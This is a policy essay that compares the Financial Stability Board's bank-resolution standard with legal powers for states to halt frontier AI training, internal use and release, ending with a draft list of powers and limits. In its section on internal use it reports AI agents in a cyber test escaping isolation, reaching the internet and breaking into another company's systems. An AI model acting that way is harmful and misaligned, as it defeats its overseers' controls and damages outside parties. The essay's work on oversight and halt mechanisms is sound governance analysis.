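# The Financial Stability Board's Key Attributes as a model for international AI halt powers

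## What the Key Attributes are and why they are compared with AI halt powers

The Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions are an international standard for the national laws that deal with a failing bank, insurer or other financial firm whose collapse could damage the wider economy. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which national financial authorities coordinate their work, adopted the standard in 2011. The standard's twelve parts set out the powers a state should write into law before such a firm fails, and the planning and cross-border arrangements that make those powers usable. Resolution means official action to restructure or close a failing financial firm outside ordinary insolvency while its vital services continue. The public body that holds and uses the powers is called the resolution authority.

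Governments face a similar question about whether to give themselves, in advance, legal authority to order an AI company to stop developing its most capable systems. If many states are to hold such authority, someone has to define what it should include and check which states have enacted it, as the FSB has done for legal powers over banks.

### Lehman Brothers and the two options of 2008

In an ordinary insolvency, a court or its appointee takes charge of a company, freezes the claims against it, sells what it owns and pays creditors in the order set by law. This works tolerably for a company such as a furniture maker, but a large financial firm depends on short-term borrowing and on other firms' willingness to trade with it. Both disappear once the freeze begins, and those the firm owes cannot collect their money. The alternative in 2008 was a bail-out, in which the government put in public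 money and creditors avoided losses they had agreed to risk.

Lehman Brothers was a New York investment bank. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) counted 2,985 Lehman legal entities in some 50 countries. One Lehman company could make a trade and another could book it, and the holding company in New York managed the cash for the rest.

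The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and closes failed banks, described Lehman's last days before bankruptcy in *The Orderly Liquidation of Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2011). On 9 September 2008, the US Treasury Secretary asked Bank of America to look into buying Lehman and said the government would not help. Bank of America refused to take on some $65–67 billion of Lehman's property loans and other investments, and bought a different firm. Barclays, a British bank, could not get immediate approval from its regulators and dropped out on 14 September. Lehman's holding company filed for bankruptcy at 1:30 the next morning.

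Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, told Congress in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers* (2010) that the Federal Reserve could lend for short periods against adequate collateral, and that Lehman already had access to such loans. To open on Monday, he said, Lehman needed capital and an open-ended guarantee of its debts, and no agency had authority to provide either. Bernanke was defending his own institution's conduct, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision supports the wider point that no single US agency had the power to resolve all the significant parts of the group. The United States had a special regime for failing banks, which the FDIC had used for over 75 years, but it covered banks with insured deposits, and Lehman's holding company was not one.

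Lehman's British arm depended on New York for cash and went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, on the same day. Proceedings followed in Switzerland, Japan, Singapore, Germany and elsewhere, and the Basel Committee judged coordination among them "limited, at best". This was partly because each insolvency official owed legal duties to the creditors of one entity, and helping a colleague abroad could conflict with those duties.

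The damage also reached people who had never dealt with Lehman. The FDIC traces one channel through the Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund (a pool of short-term loans that savers treat almost as cash). The fund held $785 million of Lehman's debt, little more than one per cent of its assets. Its investors asked for about $40 billion back within two days. Over the week, investors withdrew roughly $310 billion from money market funds across the United States, until the Treasury announced a temporary guarantee. The bankruptcy therefore did not keep public money out of the crisis. Timothy Geithner told Congress in *Statement of Treasury Secretary Timothy F. Geithner* (2010) that the run left governments no choice but to intervene on an unprecedented scale.

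Lehman's reorganisation plan of January 2011 estimated that senior unsecured creditors would recover 21.4 per cent of what the holding company owed them. The FDIC thought that a quick resolution, with systems and staff kept in place, could have left them substantially more and prevented much of the panic selling. The FDIC had just received the power to carry out such resolutions, and nobody can test its claim. It is harder to dispute that officials who wanted an option between bankruptcy and bail-out had no law that provided one.

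### The standard of 2011

One possible remedy was an international insolvency law for financial firms. The Basel Committee thought such a law was unlikely, and expected each government to put its own taxpayers and creditors first in a crisis. It recommended a middle course in which states keep their national laws but make the tools in them more alike, plan ahead and share information.

The FSB took up that approach. Its secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. According to its press release of November 2011, its members were financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international institutions and standard-setting bodies. Its decisions are not legally binding. The FSB's Plenary, the meeting of its members, adopted the Key Attributes in October 2011. On 4 November the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, endorsed them at Cannes and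 committed themselves in the *Cannes Summit Final Declaration* (2011) to "undertake the necessary legislative changes". On the same day the FSB published a first list of 29 financial firms of global systemic importance, which it has updated every November. A bank on the list is called a global systemically important bank (G-SIB).

Each attribute has a number, and "KA 3" means the third. In outline, following the FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024) and the summary in the BIS's *FSB Key Attributes* (2019), they are:

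- KA 1, scope: the regime covers any financial firm whose failure could be systemic, including holding companies and branches of foreign firms.
- KA 2, resolution authority: each state names a public body to use the powers and gives it independence, staff and legal protection.
- KA 3, resolution powers: the authority can replace managers, transfer or sell the business, impose losses on creditors or close the firm.
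- KA 4, financial contracts and client assets: netting and collateral rights stay enforceable, but the authority can briefly stop counterparties from terminating contracts.
- KA 5, safeguards: creditors bear losses in their legal order, and none loses more than in a liquidation.
- KA 6, funding: private sources pay for resolution, and the state recovers any public money it lends.
- KA 7, legal framework for cross-border cooperation: national law lets the authority work with foreign counterparts and give effect to their measures.
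- KA 8, crisis management groups: the home authority of each global firm and its main host authorities meet in a standing group.
- KA 9, cross-border agreements: those authorities agree firm by firm on how they will cooperate.
- KA 10, resolvability assessments: authorities regularly check whether the plan for a firm would work.
- KA 11, recovery and resolution planning: the firm plans how to save itself, and the authority plans what to do if that fails.
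- KA 12, information: firms can supply the data authorities need, and no legal barrier stops authorities from sharing it in confidence.

The wording of the twelve Key Attributes has not changed since October 2011, but the FSB has supplemented them with eight annexes, four from 2011 and four from 2014. In April 2024 it revised one of the 2014 annexes, which covers payment systems, clearing houses and similar infrastructure. The FSB describes the annexes as guidance that does "not form part of the Key Attributes standard", although its manuals for assessing compliance include the components of the annexes it considers important. The FSB is still working on the guidance, and its publications from April 2026 include responses to a consultation on which insurers must have recovery and resolution plans.

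This division of labour looks relatively easy to borrow for AI. Legislators could enact a short text on powers once, and technical bodies could revise the thresholds and definitions under it as the technology changes. This assumes that the powers will become outdated more slowly than the technical detail, which is more likely to hold in banking than in AI.

### What an AI halt power could stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Developers produce such a model in a training run, in which many specialised chips, often working for weeks or months, repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers, called the model weights, make up the finished model, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. Training a model and later using it both require processing capacity, called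 compute. Developers measure the total compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

An AI halt power is legal authority for a state to order frontier AI training, internal use or release to stop. An order would have to reach something different in each case. Training happens in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity and have an owner. Internal use begins when a company uses a finished model for its own projects, perhaps including research on the next model, before any customer has seen it. Release can mean giving access through the company's servers, which the company can withdraw, or publishing the weights, which nobody can recall, so an order against publication has to come beforehand.

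A standby authority is a power that a state enacts in advance and uses only when stated conditions are met. Several 2026 proposals would create one over the release of AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two proposals from leading developers. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's could not block them. In a letter to G20 finance ministers published at the end of August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned of the cyber risk from frontier models and asked authorities to support safe release and deployment (FSB, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, he wrote that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for managing how such models are developed and released.

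### The case for the comparison

No published proposal appears to apply the Key Attributes to AI halts. Writers on international AI institutions mostly use other models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws on nuclear inspection and non-proliferation, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the UN climate convention and the World Trade Organization. Proposals that do borrow from finance usually concern supervision. In July 2026, for example, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body patterned on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The closest proposal is probably *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which sets out an early warning and response system for frontier AI and cites the FSB's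 2011 policy measures. The comparison with halt powers is therefore an inference from the Key Attributes and their record.

The strongest version of the comparison rests on three resemblances. The first is that both fields have few firms that matter. The FSB's first list had 29 names, and even fewer companies can pay for a frontier training run. Authorities can get to know each firm and prepare for it individually, which would be hopeless with thousands. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related case for regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, and notes that American law already regulates financial services and insurance at the level of the firm.

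Failing financial firms and frontier AI models can both cause harm across borders. Lehman's British arm failed within hours of its parent, and a frontier model can reach users in most countries on the day of its release. Model weights are also easier to move between countries than money. A state acting alone can do little more than stop AI work on its own territory. The officials who wound up Lehman country by country were in roughly the same position, which is why the FSB asked states to align their laws.

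The comparison also depends on timing. Lehman filed for bankruptcy six days after the Treasury called Bank of America. Congress did not supply the missing power until the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, 22 months later. How fast an AI emergency would unfold is uncertain, but the argument assumes only that it would unfold faster than a legislature could act. Chatham House, a London policy institute, applies the same reasoning to AI crises in general when it recommends ready-to-use instruments that states agree on beforehand.

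Another of Bernanke's lessons may apply to AI more directly than any of these. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had supervised Lehman's parent company under a voluntary programme with no basis in statute. In the summer of 2008, supervisors could see that the firm was short of cash and urged its managers to act, but they lacked sufficient authority to compel them. A government that relies on AI developers' voluntary commitments is in much the same position, however good its information.

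### A failing firm and a thriving one

Resolution keeps a failing firm's vital services running, whereas an AI halt would stop an activity at a firm that may be thriving. The FSB designed its standard to prevent the sort of sudden stop that was dangerous in 2008, when payments froze and contracts collapsed. With frontier AI, the danger would come from continuing the work, and stopping it is the remedy. The bank standard includes orders to stop, such as a moratorium on payments to creditors, but these give authorities time to save the parts of the business that others depend on.

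The condition for using the powers cannot carry over to AI either. A resolution authority acts when a firm is no longer viable or soon will not be, and the firm's accounts provide at least some evidence of that. An AI developer's accounts provide no evidence of whether its next model is dangerous, and the company may be most profitable just when the case for a halt is strongest.

Compensation is another difficulty. KA 5 protects creditors and shareholders from losing more than they would have lost in a liquidation, which for a failing bank is often nearly everything. For a thriving AI developer, the natural baseline is the profit it would have made without the halt. A state that used that baseline might owe enormous sums for every halt, so an AI standard would need a different rule, or a limit on how long a halt can last without payment.

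How much the difference matters depends on what the state stops. Nobody outside the company relies on a model still in training, so an order to interrupt training would not disrupt any service. Once hospitals, banks and software firms rely on a released model for their daily work, withdrawing it would resemble closing a bank, and the authority would need to know beforehand which users cannot do without it and what could replace it.

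## The minimum list of powers

KA 3 sets out the kind of legal powers that US officials lacked when Lehman failed. Its core, KA 3.2, lists twelve powers that a resolution authority should have over a failing firm. The FSB presents the list as a minimum. A state may give its authority more powers, and the authority may leave most of the twelve unused in any one case, but a law that omits one of them falls short of the standard.

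### The twelve powers

Four of the powers let the authority take control of the firm. It can replace directors and senior managers and recover money, including bonuses, from those responsible for the failure. It can appoint an administrator to manage the firm and restore whatever is still viable. It can operate the firm itself, including by ending or continuing contracts, buying or selling assets, and writing down debt. It can also require other companies in the same group to keep supplying essential services, such as computer systems or staff administration, to the failing firm or to whoever takes over its business.

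The authority can also override the owners and go ahead with a merger or a large sale without a shareholder vote. Such deals often require one, and shareholders who still hope for a rescue have good reason to hold out.

The authority can also transfer assets. It can sell all or part of the business to a solvent buyer. If it has no buyer yet, it can set up a bridge institution, a temporary company that runs the critical functions. It can also move bad loans and assets that are hard to value into a separate company, which runs them down. Under KA 3.3, these transfers don't need creditors' consent and don't count as a default that would let the firm's trading partners end their contracts. KA 3.4 lets the authority return assets from the bridge institution if the initial division proves wrong, within limits such as a deadline.

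Bail-in imposes losses on owners and creditors. The authority writes down the shares first and then the unsecured debts in their legal order, and it can turn what remains of those debts into new shares. This recapitalises the firm or its successor without public money. KA 3.6 requires that the authority be able to combine bail-in with other measures, such as new managers and a new business plan, because a recapitalised bank with the old business may fail again.

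Two of the powers let the authority temporarily suspend rights or payments. Many financial contracts let the other party end them early if a bank enters resolution, and the authority can suspend that right. KA 4.3 requires this suspension to be "strictly limited in time", for example to two business days. The authority can also suspend the firm's payments to unsecured creditors and stop creditors from seizing its property, but payments to clearing houses and payment systems continue.

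Finally, the authority can close the firm, or part of it, and wind it down. Insured depositors must get their money in good time, and customers must regain access to their transaction accounts promptly, for example within seven days.

KA 3.7 adds two powers for insurers. One of them, which is closer to an AI halt than anything in the main list, lets the authority stop an insurer from writing new policies while it continues to honour the old ones (run-off). An order that stopped an AI developer from training new models but left its released models in service would work similarly. KA 3.8 supports this kind of selective action by requiring that the authority be able to apply different powers to different parts of one business.

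### Fixed outcomes and open legal routes

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) left the drafting to each state. Under its *Key Attributes Assessment Methodology for the Banking Sector* (2016), assessors judge a power by whether the authority can achieve the outcome with it, whatever the national law calls it. The law need not contain the word "bail-in" if the state can reach the same result by closing the old bank and giving its creditors shares and debt of a new company. An authority that can run a bank itself does not need a power to appoint an administrator. A different agency may set up the bridge institution, as long as the resolution authority can transfer business to it and arrange for its management.

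This freedom has limits, which distinguish resolution from ordinary supervision and insolvency. Resolution powers must be able to affect the rights of third parties, and an administrative body must be able to use them without the consent of the bank, its shareholders or its creditors. A state may still require a court order, but only if the court can act fast enough. The Financial Stability Board notes that a bank may have to enter resolution within hours, and suggests shortened deadlines and applications without notice to the bank. Where the law does not clearly set out a power, the state under assessment must show that its authority has a sufficient legal basis for using it.

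An AI standard could use this technique with little change. It could require, for example, that the authority be able to stop any training run above a given size within a day. An assessor could check for that outcome whether a state provided for it in a licensing law or in emergency legislation. The rule on burden of proof would probably matter more than in banking, because governments reluctant to pass new AI laws will be tempted to claim that their trade or emergency powers already suffice.

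### Who holds the powers

KA 2.1 requires each state to designate an administrative authority, which can be a central bank, a supervisor, a deposit insurer, a finance ministry or a body created for the purpose. KA 2.5 requires the authority to have operational independence, sound governance, accountability, and enough money and expertise to handle a large and complex firm. In assessing independence, the Financial Stability Board looks for safeguards against political and industry influence, including rules on appointing and removing the authority's head and on conflicts of interest. Independence does not have to be complete, and a government may require its own approval for steps that affect public funds.

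KA 2.6 protects the authority and its staff from liability for what they do, or fail to do, in good faith. Without that protection, an official who must decide over a weekend whether to wipe out a bank's shareholders might well delay.

The BIS explains the remaining safeguards on the grounds that resolution can interfere with contractual, statutory and even constitutional rights. KA 5.2 gives creditors a right to compensation if they lose more than they would have in a liquidation. Under KA 5.4 and 5.5, the authority must respect due process, but the resolution law should not let courts block or reverse measures the authority takes lawfully and in good faith. Courts should only be able to award compensation for those measures.

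For AI, independence from government may be harder to arrange than independence from industry. A security ministry is an obvious candidate for the halt authority because it can handle secret evidence, but governments also use frontier models. In *The Law of Stop*, Bar-Ilan University law professor Oren Perez (2026) recounts that Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5 only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the US government. An authority that belongs to a customer of the developer has a conflict of interest whenever it considers a halt, so the rules on conflicts would have to cover the state's use of the models.

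### The twelve powers applied to an AI halt

The table lists the powers in the order of KA 3.2, each with one of three verdicts inferred from the FSB's text. A power carries over if an AI authority could use it for much the same purpose. It needs rewriting if its legal form is useful but its object or purpose would have to change. It has no counterpart if it would have no use in a halt.

| Power in KA 3.2 | Verdict | Reason |
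|---|---|---|
| (i) Replace managers and recover money from them | Needs rewriting | A halt does not imply that managers failed. Removal would make sense only for managers who defy an order. |
| (ii) Appoint an administrator | Carries over, in part | An official inside the developer could enforce the halt, but would have no business to rescue. |
| (iii) Operate and restructure the firm | Needs rewriting | The authority has to direct certain computing work and can leave the rest of the company alone. |
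| (iv) Require continuity of essential services | Carries over, in part | It fits released models that others depend on, but not a model still in training. |
| (v) Override shareholders | No counterpart | A regulator's order to stop needs no shareholder vote, and a halt involves no merger or sale. |
| (vi) Transfer assets to a third party | Needs rewriting | Selling a dangerous model to a rival would spread the danger. The useful form is custody of the weights. |
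| (vii) Set up a bridge institution | Needs rewriting | A temporary operator could run approved models for essential users if the developer cannot or will not. |
| (viii) Set up a vehicle for bad assets | No counterpart | The vehicle exists to manage and run down doubtful loans. |
| (ix) Bail-in | No counterpart | A halt does not start from losses that creditors must absorb. |
| (x) Suspend early termination rights | Needs rewriting | Lenders and landlords should not be able to end contracts merely because of a halt, but two days would be too short. |
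| (xi) Suspend payments and creditor claims | Needs rewriting | A temporary freeze with named exceptions is a good form for a halt, applied to computing instead of payments. |
| (xii) Close and wind down the firm | Needs rewriting | The object would be one model or project, with notice to users and time to move to a substitute. |

None of the powers applies to an AI halt unchanged. Two come closest because they deal with control and dependence, which a halt also involves, while most of the others deal with money. The three with no counterpart are for selling, cleaning up or recapitalising a failing business.

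The administrator is the more useful of the two. In banking, this person takes the authority's instructions, reports to it regularly and may need its consent for major decisions. An administrator at an AI company could monitor what the computers are running and overrule attempts to evade an order. Qualified people would be hard to find at first. Insolvency practitioners have run failed companies for generations, but few people outside the AI developers know how to supervise a frontier training cluster, and most of those few have worked for a developer.

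Continuity of services is a harder problem. A resolution authority keeps a bank's payment system running because the service is harmless, but an AI service that hospitals use might run on the model that caused the halt. An AI authority could then require the developer to continue the service only with an older or weaker model, which the developer would have to keep available.

### What an AI halt has to stop

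The bank list includes no power to stop a training run, order outside companies to cut off compute, secure model weights or stop a developer from using its own model internally. Researchers have worked on these tasks for several years, most thoroughly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they have proposed international agreements to halt frontier AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three capacities that authorities may need: restricting training, restricting inference (running a finished model) and restricting post-training (further adjustment that can give a finished model new abilities).

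They then list 35 measures in six groups and grade each for technological readiness. The groups are locating chips, controlling chip manufacture, monitoring compute, monitoring developers by other means, limiting the spread of models, and overseeing research. Fifteen measures are graded "high", meaning that no technical hurdle remains, 12 "medium", meaning that real-world use would take significant effort, and 8 "low", meaning that even working prototypes are missing. These grades are preliminary estimates. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and imposing controls at the level of the data centre are all ready, but controls built into the chips and monitoring by software are not. Embedded auditors, whom Barnett and colleagues compare to the finance industry's compliance monitors, are graded "medium".

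Most of the 35 measures give an authority information, and a smaller number let it stop something. An authority has to know where the chips are before it can switch them off, but a duty to report chips belongs with planning and information rather than in the list of powers. A legislature drafting standby powers can therefore keep that list much shorter than MIRI's catalogue.

Stopping a training run is the easiest of the four missing tasks. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. For now, training therefore happens in a few places that are hard to hide, but developers and smaller research groups are working on distributed training, which splits a run among many smaller sites. An order that names one data centre would not stop such a run, so the power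 should cover the whole run, wherever it takes place.

A model is much harder to control once its training run has finished. Barnett argues that nobody can verify that a model has been deleted. Training already spreads many copies over many chips, and developers save numerous intermediate versions, known as checkpoints. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a developer could keep a secret copy much more easily than an outside thief could take one. A power to order deletion may still be worth having, but other states could not rely on it. A power to lock the weights where they are and forbid copying is stronger, and it is most useful before anyone has had reason to make copies.

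Cutting off compute requires orders to companies other than the developer. KA 3.2 lets a bank authority give orders to companies in the failing firm's own group and buy services from outsiders, but an AI developer may rent its computers from an unrelated cloud company. Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. The model's provider usually controls some of these, while the business using the agent, a cloud operator, a chip maker or an electricity company may control the rest.

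A stop at only one of the six places can fail. If the provider stops the model, instructions already issued may still take effect. If someone shuts down the agent's server, the program can restart elsewhere. Cutting the electricity may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it does not recall messages or payments already sent. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that provides for a halt at several of these places at once. A common list should therefore let the authority issue a single order to everyone who controls part of the system.

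Legislators are most likely to forget the power over internal use, because the public sees AI only on release. In July 2026, during an internal test of cyber capabilities at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A power over release would not have covered that test. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model still in development. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but, as Perez notes, development continued. A law that merely allowed an authority to "pause" a model would leave unclear whether that meant stopping some internal activities, isolating the model or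 halting its development.

Two American bills contain partial lists of these powers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "full shutdown" that covered training, the model and all versions of it under the developer's control. It would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to stop inference, end access, suspend a particular pattern of use or shut a system down. By Perez's account, these powers apply to systems in operation, so a legislature that copied the bill would have to add a power to halt training.

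Both bills would also require developers to build the means to stop their systems, and some evidence suggests that this matters as much as the legal power. Perez examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle, but either legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126) was missing. These totals seem to favour simply passing a law, but in cases involving agents or physical harm, what was missing was mostly the technology.

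These figures are rough. Two language models did the first round of coding and agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent of cases. Perez's rules also classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The database covers systems already in use, so it provides little evidence about interrupting a training run. Still, the result for agents is plausible, and frontier developers are moving towards agents. KA 3.8 requires the bank authority to have the "legal and operational capacity" to act. In AI, developers and their suppliers would hold much of the operational capacity, and the law would have to require them to have it.

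### Whether a common minimum invites abuse

Under an international minimum, every participating government would be expected to have the power to enter AI companies, lock up their most valuable property and cut off their computers. Some of those governments have weak courts, and others might use the powers to punish a company for its politics or to force changes in what its models say. An international standard would make such conduct look respectable. Governments could also invent a pretext more easily than in banking, because the evidence that a model is dangerous is technical and often secret.

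Supporters of halt powers concede part of this. Barnett and colleagues describe their measures as a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development", and they list extreme concentration of power among the risks of AI. They argue that early, targeted controls would avoid the need for more invasive ones later, because controlling models that already exist requires monitoring far more computers. This is a reasonable argument about total intrusion, but it does not address the risk to a company from a government acting in bad faith.

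The events of June 2026 are a better reply. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order requiring the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government has not published the order and, according to Perez, disclosed no specific national-security finding, although it pointed to a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

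Much of what is public about the order comes from Anthropic, an interested party. But the episode shows that a government without a dedicated halt power can still bring about a halt, with fewer constraints than a dedicated law would probably impose. For such a state, a standard that includes limits could reduce the room for abuse. This argument is weaker for a state that has no means of forcing a halt today, because the standard would create a new power there.

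The bank standard at least shows that powers and limits can go into the same text. A state that enacts all twelve powers but gives them to a minister's personal appointee does not comply, because it fails KA 2. The Financial Stability Board suggests that a state should remove the authority's head early only for reasons set out in law, and should make those reasons public. Staff immunity does not exclude judicial review, and the restriction on court remedies does not protect measures an authority takes in bad faith or outside its powers.

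An AI standard would need tighter limits than these in at least three respects. First, courts should have more power than KA 5.5 allows. The remedy for a wrongful bank resolution is limited to compensation for good reason, since reversing it after the authority has sold the business and converted the debts would cause chaos. But a developer can usually resume an interrupted training run from its last checkpoint, so a court that lifts a mistaken halt does little damage beyond the delay already suffered. Second, custody of weights needs a special rule. If nobody can verify that a developer has deleted its copies, a government's claim to have taken none can't be verified either, so the law should let the authority lock the weights without ever holding a usable copy. Third, limits in a halt law achieve little if the government can use export controls or emergency powers to reach the same result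 without those limits. The FSB accepts any legal route that works, which is convenient for judging whether a state has enough power, but an AI standard could not be so permissive.

These limits would still exist only in statute, and a government that ignores its own courts will ignore them too. The strongest response available under an international standard is to withhold approval from such a state.

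### An illustrative list

The following draft is an illustration of how a minimum list for AI might look in the FSB's form, with the outcomes fixed and the legal routes open. The conditions for using the powers would need separate rules. The authority should be able to:

1. stop any training run above a set amount of compute, including further training of a finished model, wherever the run takes place;
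2. stop a developer's internal use of a model, either altogether or for named purposes such as AI research;
3. suspend access to a released model, and forbid the publication of weights before it happens;
4. order any supplier of compute, whether or not it belongs to the developer's group, to withdraw it from a named run or model;
5. lock all copies of a model's weights in place, forbid further copying and require the developer to preserve its logs;
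6. place an official inside the developer who can see what its computers are running and countermand instructions that would defeat an order;
7. require the developer or a temporary operator to keep approved models available to essential users;
8. require developers and compute suppliers to maintain and test the means of carrying out these orders.

The limits would have the same status as the powers, and an assessor would mark a state down for omitting either:

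- An operationally independent body issues every order and publishes its legal basis and reasons, apart from details that would themselves cause danger.
- Each order lapses on a fixed date unless the authority renews it on fresh evidence, and it states what the developer must show for work to resume.
- A court can suspend or reverse an order that the evidence does not support.
- The authority may not keep or use a copy of the weights.
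- The government may not use another law to impose the same halt without these limits.

This draft's most serious omission is a power over research. Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates cited by Barnett. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train when a halt begins. A year later it would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slow rate and less than 2 × 10²⁴ at the fast one. A fixed compute threshold would soon allow dangerous training runs, and repeatedly lowering it would extend the controls to ever smaller computers and more owners.

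Barnett therefore thinks that governments would probably need some restrictions on research if a halt lasted more than a few months. He and his colleagues discuss measures such as tracking leading researchers, interviewing them regularly about their work and monitoring their computers. These powers carry the greatest risk of abuse of any in the catalogue, and many governments would probably refuse to sign a common minimum that included them. Without them, the draft suits an emergency halt of some months, during which governments would have to decide whether they wanted a longer one.

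## Which firms are covered and when the powers may be used

KA 1 of the Key Attributes covers a wide range of firms, but KA 3.1 restricts when an authority may use the KA 3.2 powers on them.

### Scope under KA 1

KA 1.1 covers any financial institution that "could be systemically significant or critical if it fails". Even a bank in excellent health is covered if its collapse would do enough damage. The law should make clear beforehand which firms are covered.

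The FSB extends the regime to holding companies, since managers often run a whole group from one, as they did at Lehman. The regime also covers unregulated companies that matter to the group's business, such as a subsidiary that owns the computers and employs the back-office staff. The FSB's *Second Thematic Review on Resolution Regimes* (2016) found that only four of the 24 member jurisdictions explicitly covered such companies. The regime also extends to branches of foreign banks. A branch has no legal existence separate from the bank, so without this rule a host authority might have nothing local to act against. States already bound to respect the home authority's measures may leave branches out.

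By the same reasoning, an AI standard would cover a developer's parent company, the affiliate that holds its chips, and any training run a foreign developer carries out in local data centres. Covering foreign runs matters most for states that host large data centres but have no frontier developer. If their law covered only domestic developers, they could contribute very little to a joint halt.

KA 1.3 also requires every domestically incorporated firm of global systemic importance to have at least a recovery and resolution plan, regular resolvability assessments and cross-border agreements between its authorities. The annual G-SIB list therefore determines which banks must prepare, but an authority can also resolve a bank that isn't on it. For example, the Financial Stability Board's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) notes that Britain passed an act in 2025 that lets the Bank of England use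 the industry's money to recapitalise and transfer a small bank.

### How banks get on the list

The scores behind the list come from the Basel Committee. Its method, in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks*, measures how much harm a bank's failure would cause and deliberately leaves out how likely the failure is. Each year the Committee collects data from a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks. It uses 13 indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20 per cent:

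- size: the bank's total exposures, such as loans and investments;
- cross-border activity: claims and debts outside the home country;
- interconnectedness: claims on and debts to other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued;
- substitutability: the bank's share of payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting and trading, where customers would have to find a replacement;
- complexity: privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale.

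A bank's score on an indicator is its share of the sample's total, multiplied by 10,000. A bank with 3 per cent of all exposures scores 300 points for size. The Committee combines the indicators within each category and then averages the five categories. It caps substitutability at 500 points because it found in 2013 that this category was raising the scores of banks dominant in payments and custody more than intended. The cut-off has stayed at 130 points since the end of 2012, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

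The Spanish bank Santander, for example, scored 208 points overall on data for the end of 2025, with 493 for cross-border activity, 178 for size and 166 for complexity, according to OKdiario's *Banco Santander gana más peso en la banca mundial* (2026). Cross-border activity accounts for nearly half of the overall score. Santander holds less than 2 per cent of the sample's exposures, but it does a good deal of its business in countries whose authorities would have to deal with its failure.

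The FSB's latest list, published on 25 November 2026, contains 29 banks, eight of them American and five Chinese. Each higher band of 100 points brings a larger capital buffer, which is extra shareholders' money that the bank must hold to absorb losses. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) lists JPMorgan Chase as the only bank with a buffer of 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Five banks face 2 per cent, seven face 1.5 per cent and sixteen face 1 per cent. Regulators try to keep the top band, at 3.5 per cent, empty as a deterrent to further growth. Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that BNP Paribas moved up a band and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down, but that membership has not changed since 2023.

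Supervisors can depart from a bank's calculated score, but only in exceptional cases and with documented, verifiable evidence. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires a home supervisor to make a stronger case for lighter treatment of its own bank than for stricter treatment, while other supervisors need a stronger case for stricter treatment. An AI standard should probably copy this rule, since few governments will propose extra duties for their own leading developer.

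The score would transfer badly to AI because it is relative. A bank's score falls when the rest of the sample grows faster. That works for measuring a bank's importance to world finance, but a model that can help someone attack a power grid remains just as dangerous when a rival builds a stronger one.

The process is also slow. The November 2026 list is based on data from the end of 2025, and its higher buffers apply from January 2028. A frontier developer could train and replace several models in that time. An annual list could still determine which developers must draw up plans and maintain the means to shut systems down. But the halt power would have to cover any developer, listed or not, as soon as its work met the conditions for an order.

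### Entry before insolvency

Under KA 3.1, resolution should begin when a firm is no longer viable, or is likely to become unviable, and has no reasonable prospect of recovery. The law should allow resolution to start before the firm's debts exceed its assets (balance-sheet insolvency) and before losses have wiped out all shareholders' equity.

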